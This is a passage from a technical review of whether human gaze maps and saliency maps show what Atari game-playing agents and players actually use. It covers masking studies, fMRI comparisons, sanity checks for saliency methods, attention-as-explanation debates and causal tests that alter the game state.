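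Right after such a jump, an eye tracker would show the batter looking at bare ground. The batter could still be following the ball with peripheral vision, an explanation that Vater and Mann tested in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 14 students watched a circle move towards a cross. If the circle changed speed, they had to look at the cross, keep track of the circle from the corner of the eye, and press a button when it reached the cross. The circle disappeared 1 or 1.5 seconds after the change, so in some trials they had longer to watch it peripherally. Extra time didn't improve participants' timing in this experiment or in a second one, because they had learned enough while their eyes were still on the circle.

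People's eyes can follow a target that has vanished. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture* describes an experiment in which a target moving slowly in a circle on a screen disappeared for 0.4 to 1 second at a time, and people's eyes kept moving in the right direction. Such a target is very different from a cricket ball, but the result suggests that an action can depend mostly on something the person looked at a moment ago, which a map of their current gaze leaves out.

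Looking at the ball doesn't guarantee good performance either. In *The role of prediction and visual tracking strategies during manual interception* (Arthur, Vine and colleagues, 2024), 41 people intercepted tennis balls in virtual reality. Those who tracked the ball more closely did better, but the relationship was weak.

Eye tracking also misses some of what drivers attend to. In Johnson and colleagues' simulator, drivers relied on memory for their speed while they looked at the car ahead. Krauss and Yairi (2025) report in *Revealing Covert Attention by Analyzing Human and Reinforcement Learning Agent Gameplay* that players of the racing game Enduro mostly look at the distant road and other cars. Players can hardly steer without knowing where their own car is, so they must track it through peripheral vision or memory.

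When a Breakout player's gaze map marks the empty spot where the ball will come down and the agent's saliency map marks the ball, the player and the agent may still be using the same information.

### How much players use outside the point of gaze

Krauss and Yairi (2026), in *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, tried to measure how much players use information that gaze doesn't capture. Using all 20 games in Atari-HEAD, they trained networks to predict a player's action from the frame the player saw. Some networks received only a circle around the player's gaze, with a radius of about six degrees, and everything outside it was replaced with the average frame. That radius is generous, since vision researchers often put the edge of the zone around the fovea at four or five degrees.

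The loss is a percentage of the accuracy a network gains over always guessing the most common action. For example, if that guess is right 30% of the time and a network given the whole frame is right 70% of the time (both numbers are invented), the gain is 40 points. A 35% loss is then 14 points, which lowers the network's accuracy to 56%.

| Information removed | Median loss in prediction |
|---|---|
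| Everything outside the circle | 35.3% to 43.9% |
| Frames from the previous 2.25 seconds | 1.5% to 15.5% |
| Gaze maps given as an extra input | 2.1% to 2.8% |

The ranges depend on what else the network received, and the losses vary a lot between games.

Players probably depend heavily on things they aren't looking at, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. The circle covers only about a tenth of the Atari-HEAD screen, so hiding the rest was bound to hurt performance. Krauss and Yairi cite work on photographs in which peripheral vision contributed more to recognizing a scene overall, but central vision contributed more per unit area. They also point out that they lack the natural comparison, a network that sees everything except the circle.

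Memory makes it harder still. A player who remembers where their ship is doesn't need to see it, but a network that predicts the player's action does. Much of the loss could therefore reflect what players remember. The 15.5% in the table comes from networks that were given only the circle. Earlier glimpses helped them much more than they helped networks given the whole frame, which could often get the same information from the current screen. The difference between memory and peripheral vision matters less for the comparison with agents, because a map of current gaze misses both.

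The loss also varied widely across situations. Krauss and Yairi sorted the frames into five groups by how well each network predicted the player's action. In the largest group, about a third of all frames, the circle was nearly enough, and accuracy reached about 95%. In another 23% of frames, accuracy fell from about 85% to below 40% without the surroundings. In one such frame from Space Invaders, the player is looking at the aliens while the player's cannon is under a shield. The player moves right to get a clear shot. The networks given only the circle predicted that the player would fire at once, because the shield was outside the circle.

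The groups overlap a good deal, and their names (such as "focus decides") reflect the researchers' guesses. Still, gaze seems to capture human attention almost completely in some situations and poorly in others, so averaging over a whole game mixes the two kinds of situation.

### Learning a mask from what players do

Krauss and Yairi's 2025 study, since revised and retitled, tries to identify, without gaze data, the parts of the screen that a player's actions depend on. An autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them) turns the latest frames into a grid of cells, 441 of them in the revised version, with a list of features for each cell. A second network, the mask network, takes the whole screen as input and assigns each cell a value between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). The method fills the hidden cells with features from a randomly chosen frame of the same game.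 A third network, the action predictor, then predicts the player's action from this mixture.

The mask network and the action predictor train together. Leaving out some averaging, they try to make this quantity small:

L = −ln p(a) + λ Σ Ψ_i

Here p(a) is the probability that the action predictor gives to the recorded action, Ψ_i is the mask's value for cell i, and λ is the penalty for showing a cell. Only cells that lower the first term by more than λ should stay visible. If λ is 0.1, a cell that raises p(a) from 0.5 to 0.8 should be shown, because the first term falls by 0.47, but one that raises p(a) from 0.80 to 0.85 should be hidden, because the term falls by only 0.06. During training, λ changes at random and the mask network receives it as an input, so the researchers can set λ after training to get larger or smaller masks.

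The study's main advantage over the ones that compare gaze with blurring is that it applies the same method to people and agents. (The agents were pre-trained ones that outperform people on average.)

### Three seconds of gaze as the reference

To check the masks, Krauss and Yairi built a gaze map that also covers what the player looked at recently. They took the last gaze position from each of the latest 60 frames, or about three seconds of continuous play, and merged positions that lay close together. The newest position gets a weight of 1 and the oldest a weight of 0.1, with the weight falling slowly at first:

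w(τ) = 1.1 − 10^(−τ/2.95 − 1)

where τ is the time in seconds relative to now, so it is negative for earlier positions. A position from two seconds ago still has a weight of about 0.62. The curve follows an experiment on how well people can make sense of scrambled video clips of different lengths. The researchers then blurred the points by one degree and trained a network to predict the resulting map from the screen, since nobody has looked at the agents' frames.

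Unlike a single fixation, this map allows for some memory, but it still leaves out peripheral vision. Krauss and Yairi call it a point of comparison because there is no true label for what a player was attending to.

The alignment score is the share of the gaze map that falls inside the mask, divided by the share of the screen that the mask covers. For example, a mask that covers 5% of the screen and contains 16.3% of the gaze map scores 3.26. The human masks averaged 3.26 and the agents averaged 2.49, a significant difference with each game as one data point (p = 0.00031).

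A small mask can score higher than a large one even if each covers the most-viewed cells. Suppose the most-viewed 5% of the screen holds 20% of the gaze map, and the next 5% holds another 10%. A mask of the first 5% scores 4, and a mask of all 10% scores 3. The researchers describe the score as independent of the mask's size, but that is true for random masks, which score about 1 at any size, and not for masks like these. The agents' masks were larger than the human ones in four of the six games, which probably explains part of the gap in scores. It can't explain all of it, because both masks covered 4% of the screen in Freeway, which had one of the two largest gaps.

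### Freeway, Ms. Pac-Man and the number of features

The other large gap was in Ms. Pac-Man. The human mask mostly covered the area around Ms. Pac-Man and nearby ghosts, much like the gaze map. The agent's mask also covered distant ghosts and small items, and was strongest along her row of the maze. In one frame, the human mask highlights a nearby ghost that, according to the first version of the paper, the player wasn't clearly looking at and may have seen peripherally. The revised version places this ghost at the edge of the area the player was looking at.

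In Freeway, the agent's mask always covered the chicken and most of the cars, while the human mask switched between two patterns. According to the paper's first version, the human mask highlighted the cars when the chicken stood still and the road ahead when it walked. The revised version describes one pattern that highlights the chicken and another that highlights the road ahead and the cars, but it uses "walking" for both, presumably by mistake. The human masks matched gaze especially well when they highlighted the road ahead.

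The gap was smallest in Space Invaders and Riverraid. In Riverraid, the human mask covered most moving things, including purely decorative ones. The researchers suspect they had too little data for a game whose background keeps changing.

Predicting people's actions also took fewer features than predicting the agents' actions. In the first version of the study, strong masking in Ms. Pac-Man lowered prediction accuracy from 72.1% to 70.3% for people and from 72.0% to 66.9% for the agent.

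This result may be weaker evidence about attention than it seems. A person who holds a key down repeats the same action for many frames, and a predictor can get those actions right with very little information. An agent can change its action at every step, even when the choice hardly matters. The researchers didn't correct the drop in accuracy they report for how predictable each player was to begin with, but they did make that correction in their 2026 study.

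Krauss and Yairi also compared the human masks, which were derived from actions, with masks made from the gaze map. When both showed 16% of the features, the human masks gave significantly better predictions of people's actions (p = 0.0093). They acknowledge that this is to be expected, because only the human masks were trained to predict actions.

### Agents that see only the masked part

Playing the game is a more independent test. Krauss and Yairi trained four kinds of agent with an improved DQN. The plain agent received all the features. The second received only the 16% that the action-derived human mask let through, and the third received the 16% with the highest values in the gaze map. The fourth, a control, received the 84% that the human mask blocked. They trained each kind three times per game, for 10 million frames each time.

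The table gives the average over six games, on a scale where random play is 0 and the plain agent is 1.

| Agent | Relative score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1.00 |
| Human mask learned from actions | 1.10 |
| Inverted human mask | 0.68 |
| Gaze mask | 0.52 |

The 10% advantage of the agents with the human mask over the plain agents isn't significant (p = 0.238), and three runs per game are very few for reinforcement learning. The results from the games are also inconsistent. In Riverraid, the agents with the human mask did slightly worse than the plain agents during training but better in later tests. An agent can do about as well with 16% of the features, which is arguably more interesting than the 10% advantage.

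The gaze mask did significantly worse than the human mask (p = 0.0024). Krauss and Yairi caution that they tested only hard masking, which sets everything outside the mask to zero, and that gaze might work better as an extra input or a softer mask. Hard masking also puts gaze at an unfair disadvantage. A Space Invaders player looks mainly at the aliens but knows roughly where the cannon is from memory and peripheral vision. An agent with a gaze mask lacks both and may get no information about the cannon at all. Its poor results show that the places people look at don't provide enough information to play the game, but they don't show that those places are unimportant.

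The odd result was in Freeway, where the agent with the inverted mask played about as well as the plain agent, even though it was missing the features that supposedly mattered most to people.

### Do the masks show "internal attention"?

Krauss and Yairi conclude that their masks reveal what players attend to internally, whether or not they look at it. Their evidence is that the masks are enough to predict actions and match gaze better than chance. Neither finding shows that the player used what the mask highlights.

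The player's own character is a good example. The mask network and the predictor receive several frames at once, so they can infer from the character's movement which key the player has just been pressing. Because players often keep pressing the same key, that movement would predict the next action even if the player paid no attention to the character. In Enduro, the human mask includes the player's car, which gaze mostly misses, and the researchers interpret this as a likely case of covert attention or memory. They may be right, but the mask would probably include the car anyway.

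A mask can also leave out things that people use. In Enduro, the bend of the road ahead and the car's distance from the roadside may both predict which way the player will steer. If either is enough on its own, the penalty on visible cells favours showing only one, whichever the network can use more easily.

The mask network could also, in principle, encode the player's action in the shape of the mask, because it takes the whole screen as input and is trained to help the predictor. For instance, it could show a cell on the left whenever the player is about to move left. Filling the hidden cells with another frame makes this harder during training, and the results don't prove that it happened. If it did, it would favour action-derived masks over gaze masks in predicting actions and perhaps in training agents. It might also help explain the results on Freeway, because a hole in an inverted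 mask shows where the hidden object is.

Settling this would require hiding or moving an object that the mask highlights while someone is playing, and seeing whether they act differently. Krauss and Yairi mention a roughly similar experiment outside games, in which Nuthmann had people search for objects in pictures of real scenes. People did largely as well without foveal vision, but much worse with limited access to the surroundings. Neither Atari study changed what the players saw. Of the titles the 2025 study has had, *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* fits the evidence best, if "decision-relevant" means relevant for predicting the decision.

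### Brain activity and a DQN on the same frames

Brain imaging measures what goes on inside a player more directly than eye tracking does. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space* (Cross, Cockburn and colleagues, 2021), six people each played Pong, Enduro and Space Invaders for a total of four and a half hours in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers ran the frames from these games through DQNs that had learned to play without any human data, and recorded the activity in each network's four hidden layers. They fitted a weighted sum of this activity to the scanner signal in each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, and tested the fit on sessions they had left out.

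The DQN predicted activity along a route from the brain's visual areas, through the parietal cortex, to areas that prepare movement. Any network that processes the same pictures might do this to some extent, so Cross and colleagues compared the DQN with several alternatives, including a condensed form of the raw pixels, a record of the player's movements, a network that only learns to compress images, and a DQN trained on a different game. In all but one participant, the DQN trained on the game being played did better than every alternative. Learning which actions bring reward therefore seems to make a network's features more like those in the brain.

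In Pong, both the brain signals and the later layers of the DQN reflected the positions of the ball and the paddles. In Enduro, a filter that detects cars and the sides of the road was among the best predictors of brain activity in all six participants. A filter that detects the score display was among the worst in five of them. This fits the gaze studies, in which agents sometimes depend on the score and people hardly look at it.

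The brain and the network also differed in how they handled irrelevant visual changes. Enduro changes colour with the weather and the time of day, which doesn't affect how people steer. Activity in the parietal cortex best matched the DQN's filters that ignored these changes, but most of the filters still carried information about them.

None of this shows what anyone was attending to. The analysis finds information that is present in both the brain and the network, but either may hold information it doesn't use for the current action. A DQN has no gaze and receives the whole frame every time, so its features can resemble the brain's without the network selecting parts of the frame as people do. The scans are also too infrequent, at one per second, because people make two to four eye movements in that time. Cross and colleagues recorded eye movements during the scans but didn't analyse them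 for the paper, so it can't show whether the brain represented the ball more strongly when the player was looking at it.

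## Whether a saliency map shows what the network uses

Gaze is an incomplete record of what a player attends to, and a saliency map may be no better a record of what a network uses. When an agent's saliency map differs from a human gaze map, the agent may depend on different things from a person, or the saliency map may be inaccurate. A similarity score can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have tried to test saliency maps themselves, mostly without using gaze.

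### Three ways to make a map

A gradient map scores each pixel by how much the network's output for one action would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. The score is ∂S/∂x, where S is that output and x is the pixel's brightness. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for the whole frame. Some variants multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness. Another, called integrated gradients, averages the gradient over copies of the frame that range in brightness from black to the original.

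Relevance propagation starts with the network's output value and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the original output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in some simple networks a common version of this method gives exactly the gradient times the brightness of each pixel.

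Perturbation methods, such as the blurring Guo and colleagues use, make a large change to part of the frame and run the network again.

These methods can disagree about the same frame even when every calculation is correct. In an invented example, an output depends on a ball pixel, a brick pixel and a pixel of empty space, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

S = min(1, 2 × ball) + 0.3 × brick + 0.5 × empty

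| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Gradient × brightness | Change when blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brick | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Empty space | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each map has a different brightest spot. The ball's gradient is zero because its effect has levelled off. Dimming the ball slightly therefore makes no difference, although removing it makes a big difference. The empty pixel has the largest gradient because something appearing there would matter. If a player were watching the ball, only the last column would match their gaze.

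Gradient maps of real agents tend to be hard to read. Nikulin and colleagues call the gradient alternative to their own maps extremely noisy. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring partly because following the gradient tends to produce images that don't look like real frames.

### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, replacing the trained weights with random ones should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. They randomized the weights layer by layer, from the output layer down, and compared each new map with the original.

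When the researchers randomized the network's weights, the plain gradient map changed a lot. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave almost the same map even when no trained weights were left. Integrated gradients and gradient × brightness were harder to judge. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the marking of pixels as counting for or against the answer had become random almost at once, which someone looking at the maps could easily have missed.

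In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. The networks got over 95% of the training images right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues explain this with a single-layer network that slides one filter over the picture. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter's nearby positions are active. Over a plain area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

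*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object and separate networks trained to report different ones. Guided backpropagation passed this test because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. When a picture has only one object, a good map will look like an edge detector's output anyway. Atari frames have many objects, so they are a fairer test in this respect than an image of a single digit.

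### Maps that trace objects

Atari frames also make the problem worse because much of the screen is black in many games. Gradient × brightness is zero for a black pixel, so its map can mark only the things drawn on the screen, whatever the network has learned. Blurring is similarly limited because it leaves plain background unchanged and barely alters the middle of any large uniform patch.

A map that marked every object would resemble human gaze to some extent, since people look at objects too, and anyone could draw such a map without knowing the rules of the game. Suppose the fourth region of the Breakout frame in the earlier example is empty space instead of the score. The person's map is 0.80 on the ball and 0.20 on the paddle. A map with a third each on the ball, the paddle and the bricks has a CC of 0.44 with it.

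Guo and colleagues' untrained agents had an average CC of 0.170. Their maps may accurately show what the random networks react to, but these agents had not learned anything yet. A similarity to human attention above zero is therefore very weak evidence of learning, and the rise to 0.320 during training is stronger evidence.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, by Huber, Limmer and André, put blurring through the layer-by-layer test. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five perturbation methods on 1,000 frames from each game. Besides blurring, the methods were:

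- Occlusion sensitivity, which slides a square of one colour, such as black, across the frame and measures the drop in the value of the chosen action.
- RISE, which covers the frame with many random masks and gives a pixel a high score if the output tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- LIME, which cuts the frame into patches of similar pixels, blacks out different combinations, and fits a simple model to the results.
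- SARFA, which also looks at the chosen action but compares it with the others (explained below).

Most of the maps changed considerably when the output layer was randomized. The blur maps changed much less, which is a serious weakness because the output layer has the most direct effect on what the agent does. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions, made the maps depend far more on the output layer.

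This makes sense because the formula adds up the squared changes over all the actions. Random output weights will usually turn a large change in the layer below into large changes in the outputs, whatever their individual values, so the sum mostly reflects how much that layer has changed.

Guo and colleagues use the same formula. Their main agents use PPO, so the weakness may be milder than in a DQN, but it could partly explain why the maps of five separately trained agents agreed so closely.

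### Explaining one action instead of all of them

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, had already criticized maps that count changes in the value of every action. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it substantially changes the value of every move, so older methods highlight it.

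The same thing can happen in Atari. In the earlier Breakout example, blurring the ball changed the agent's three outputs from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 1, which gave the ball a saliency of 1. Suppose these outputs are a DQN's action values, and blurring the score display lowers all three by 3, to −1, −2 and −3. The agent still prefers the same action by the same margin, but the score display gets a saliency of 13.5.

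SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), the method that Puri and colleagues propose, first turns the values into shares that sum to one:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q)

Here Q(a) is the value of action a, and the sum runs over all the actions. Δp is the drop in the chosen action's share after the perturbation. D is the KL divergence between the other actions' relative shares after and before it, so D is large when the perturbation mainly reshuffles actions the agent didn't choose. The saliency combines the two:

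K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Blurring the score leaves every share unchanged, so Δp and S are both zero. Blurring the ball cuts the chosen action's share from 0.67 to 0.33 and changes the other two only a little (D is 0.12 and K is 0.89), so S is about 0.48. (Huber and colleagues write K as the divergence itself, which would reverse its effect. That is presumably a slip in the write-up.)

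Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a saliency map, 72% with a SARFA map and 41% with a map made using Greydanus and colleagues' formula. They solved 25% with maps from an older method that measures only the drop in the chosen action's value. Puri and colleagues write that the older method's maps were marginally better than no map, but by their own figures players did worse with them.

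SARFA maps helped players, and a bad map can be worse than none. But the study doesn't show that SARFA maps reflect how Stockfish chooses its moves. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which matches how the model works. A chess teacher who had never seen the program could mark the important pieces, and those marks would probably help players just as much.

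Testing saliency maps against human gaze has the same limitation. When Nikulin and colleagues score their attention maps against eye tracking, a high score shows only that the maps are plausible. It would be circular to use gaze to decide which saliency method to trust, and then use that method to show that agents attend to what people attend to.

### Uncovering a frame a few pixels at a time

Deletion and insertion tests check a saliency map against the network's behaviour. In a deletion test, researchers remove the map's highest-ranked pixels and measure how quickly the network's output falls. An insertion test starts from a fully covered frame and uncovers the highest-ranked pixels first. If the ranking is good, the output should recover quickly, and the area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered will be large.

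Huber and colleagues ran only insertion tests, because deletion is too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps. At each step they uncovered 84 of the 7,056 pixels and recorded the value and advantage the agent gave to the action it had originally chosen. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's estimate for the situation as a whole. The table gives the average areas when the covered pixels were black, next to those for a random ranking.

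| Game | Measure | Random ranking | Blur | Occlusion | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Value | 0.53 | 0.66 | 3.08 | 0.83 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Advantage | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 1.70 |
| Breakout | Value | 2.13 | 3.04 | 3.16 | 1.97 |
| Breakout | Advantage | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Frostbite | Value | 0.51 | 0.58 | 5.65 | 1.53 |
| Frostbite | Advantage | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 1.22 |
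| Space Invaders | Value | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.01 | 0.74 |
| Space Invaders | Advantage | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Blurring beats a random ranking in every row, but usually not by much, and the results vary widely from frame to frame. Of these methods, occlusion is best at finding what affects the value, and SARFA is best at finding what affects the advantage. (LIME did even better in Breakout.)

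None of these results held when the researchers covered the pixels with random noise instead of black. Blurring beat the random ranking in only three of the eight comparisons. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random ranking had a higher advantage score than every method in the main comparison. When Huber and colleagues changed the occlusion squares from black to grey, the occlusion method's value score on the noise test in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98, but its scores on the black test fell to about the level of a random ranking. A saliency method seems to score well partly because it covers pixels in a similar way to the test.

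*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, warns of the same problem in medical imaging. According to its review of earlier work, results also depend on the size of the altered patches and on whether the test follows the model's predicted answer or the correct one.

The choice of method can also change the conclusion about what an agent attends to. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues examined marked the game's score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. This suggests that the display mostly affects the agent's estimate of how good its situation is, and has little effect on which action it picks. People hardly look at the score either, so a SARFA map might match their gaze better than a blur map of the same agent.

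### Pictures the agent has never seen

One difficulty is that perturbation shows the agent images unlike those it saw in training. For example, blurring the ball leaves a faint smudge. If the output changes, the agent may have lost information about where the ball is, or the network may just react strangely to smudges. The saliency score is the same in both cases. The half-uncovered frames in an insertion test are even less like the training images.

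Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to remove information from a frame without adding any. Their test of the agents' memory had a similar problem. Shrinking the stored values by 1% changed the output most just before the ball reached the paddle. Memory might matter most at that moment, or the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance then.

One remedy is to retrain the network on altered images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes a benchmark that does this after removing the highest-ranked pixels from the training images. Several saliency methods did little better on it than random rankings. But the retrained network is no longer the one the map was supposed to explain. Games offer a better option, because researchers can move the ball and get a frame that the game could have produced.

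Blurring can also miss information the network uses. In Pong, Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached, their strong agent's map marked little except its own paddle. They concluded that the agent didn't need to watch the ball because the ball's movements were completely predictable. That could be right, but the map doesn't cover the agent's memory, so the agent may have been relying on where the ball was a moment earlier. In a comparison with human gaze, the agent would still appear to neglect the ball.

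### A cue with a known answer

The hint-pixel experiment by Greydanus and colleagues avoids many of these doubts because they planted the cue themselves. The control networks had hint pixels too, so a method that only traced edges would have marked the pixels in both kinds of network. The blur maps differed between the two kinds, which is good evidence that blurring can detect something a network has learned.

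The test was easy, though, because the hints stayed in one place and directly showed the expert's move. The networks also learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning. Greydanus and colleagues knew the right answer only for the hint pixels. Nobody knows what the control networks used, so the rest of their maps remains unchecked.

The user study has the same gap. Students had to choose the more robust agent and also say what each agent mainly used. The maps clearly helped with the agent that had real hints. After seeing the plain video, 21 of the 31 students said it used the ball, and with the maps added, 21 said the hint pixels. For the control agent, 13 students said the ball without the maps and 10 said it with them, probably because the maps also marked the paddle and the bricks. Without knowing what the control agent used, it's impossible to say whether the students who changed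 their answers were better informed.

### Do attention weights explain the output?

Attention weights avoid the problem of unfamiliar pictures because the network computes them from the ordinary frame. But a large weight doesn't guarantee that the output depends on what it multiplies, and researchers who work on language have argued about this for years.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that process a text with an LSTM and then weight the words with an attention layer. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and different weights should lead to different outputs. The rank correlation between the weights and the gradients, where 1 means the same order, was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for sorting newsgroup posts.

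They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the output was the same.

The weights agreed much better with the gradients (0.65 for film reviews) in a simpler network that processes each word separately. Agreement was probably weaker in the LSTM because its description of each word includes information about the surrounding words, so the network can get the same information from several places.

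Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. They object that Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged, so no network had learned to produce those weights. They also argue that an explanation can be good without being the only one possible.

They trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different weights. This worked, but the weights ended up less different from the originals. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple network that sees each word on its own. For film reviews, its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On the whole, the original weights did contain information about which words matter, although the alternative weights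 did just as well for diagnosing anaemia.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. For sorting news articles, setting all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights can't explain much in that task.

Later work mostly falls between the two positions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, found that attention weights are noisy predictors of importance. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce alternative weights for question answering or inference tasks, which suggests that the argument from alternative weights applies mainly to simple classification. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model told to avoid a word gave "Do not" the same average attention (0.006) whether or not it obeyed.

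The check with equal weights can also be applied to Atari agents. The baseline network used by Nikulin and colleagues is essentially their Sparse FLS agent with every attention weight fixed at the same value. The baseline scored about as well in Breakout, so the agent doesn't seem to need its attention weights there, and a map of them is doubtful evidence of what it uses to play. An attention map is more likely to show what the agent built by Mott and colleagues uses, because that agent's median score fell by about half when its attention no longer depended on memory.

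Even when an agent needs its attention layer, the location of a large weight can mislead. Each cell in Sparse FLS covers a large square, and these squares overlap, so several cells may contain the ball. As with the LSTM, the network could get the ball's position from any of these cells.

### Newer tests for agents

Researchers still have no standard test of whether an agent's saliency map is right. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes several precautions instead. It uses the same frames throughout training, as Guo and colleagues did, and compares agents under controlled conditions, so that an object's size or colour should affect all the maps alike. It also repeats the main results with other saliency methods. Even so, the paper says that attention profiles alone can't establish whether the policy uses the features they mark.

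Researchers running gaze studies could take some of these precautions with little extra work. They could score gradient, relevance and perturbation maps against the same gaze data, and distrust any difference between agents that appears with only one type of map.

*ReShap* (2026) uses SHAP, which divides an output among the input features according to what each one contributes in many combinations. From these contributions it builds a simpler, readable policy for two Atari games and one physics game. It then compares the simple policy's performance with the original agent's and reports how clear and trustworthy people find the policy. If the simple policy plays as well, the features it uses are enough to play the game, but the original network may still use others.

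Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, want to test explanation methods on a system that researchers already understand completely. They were inspired by a study that applied standard neuroscience tools to a simple microprocessor. The tools found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organized. The Atari 2600 runs on a cheaper version of the same chip.

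Maier and colleagues rebuilt the whole console in software so that gradients can be computed from the pixels on the screen back to the bytes of memory that produced them. Their versions match the reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they tested. Researchers can therefore compare a gradient method's output with the true cause of a pixel. The gradients are approximations, however, because the console's own logic has no gradients.

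So far, Maier and colleagues have shown this only for the path from the joystick to the screen, and they have not scored any saliency methods. A method that failed on the console would be hard to trust on an agent, but even one that passed would need testing on trained networks, which work very differently from a games console.

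## Changing the game to test why the agent acts

Even if the network's output depends on every object a saliency map marks, the map doesn't show how the agent uses those objects. To find that out, researchers have to change something in the game and watch how the agent plays.

### Influence and reason

Imagine two Pong agents. One moves its paddle to the ball's height and uses the opponent's position only to aim its return. The other matches the height of the opponent's paddle and uses the ball only to judge when it will arrive. Blurring either the ball or the opponent's paddle changes both agents' output, so their saliency maps have bright spots in the same places. But if the opponent stopped moving, the agent that copies the opponent would start to miss.

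An object influences the output if altering its pixels alters the output. "The paddle goes up because the ball is high" gives a reason, which is a stronger claim. It implies that the paddle will follow the ball when only the ball's position changes, and that the agent will still reach the ball when only the opponent's position changes. Blurring tests neither of these, because it only removes information. (A reason in this sense is a fact about the game that the agent's actions depend on in a particular way. The agent doesn't have to think about it.)

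Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, use a chain of causes to distinguish saliency methods from changes to the game. The game's state, such as the ball's position, determines the pixels. The pixels determine the network's output, and the outputs over many frames produce the agent's behaviour. A saliency method alters the pixels but not the state. If researchers alter the state instead, the game itself renders the new pixels.

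Altering the state can change something else that matters along with the thing under test. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving the player's character also changes its distance from every enemy.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues also checked how often researchers test their explanations. They went through 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behaviour. Only three claims came with a further experiment.

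Two of the three cases came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorized fixed patterns. They put an extra pellet next to a path their Ms. Pac-Man agent had taken in training, and the agent went past without eating it. Their Space Invaders agent usually fired from the left, which suited the normal formation of aliens. When they inverted the formation, the agent still fired from the left and failed to clear it. In the third case, Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface when its oxygen was low. They watched it play more games and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

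Some of the claims were impossible to test as worded. One said that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation could ever show that a network had not misunderstood something. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form that rules out claims like this:

{objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {a representation}, resulting in {a behaviour}

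The claim about the diver might become "if divers are salient, then the agent has learned to treat them as enemies and will fire at them as often as at enemies". Someone could then test the claim by counting the shots.

### A tunnel that moved

Breakout agents are famous for digging a tunnel through the bricks, which lets the ball bounce above the wall and score quickly. In one frame that Atrey and colleagues examined, the tunnel was very bright on the saliency map. The obvious interpretation is that the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel and aim the ball at it.

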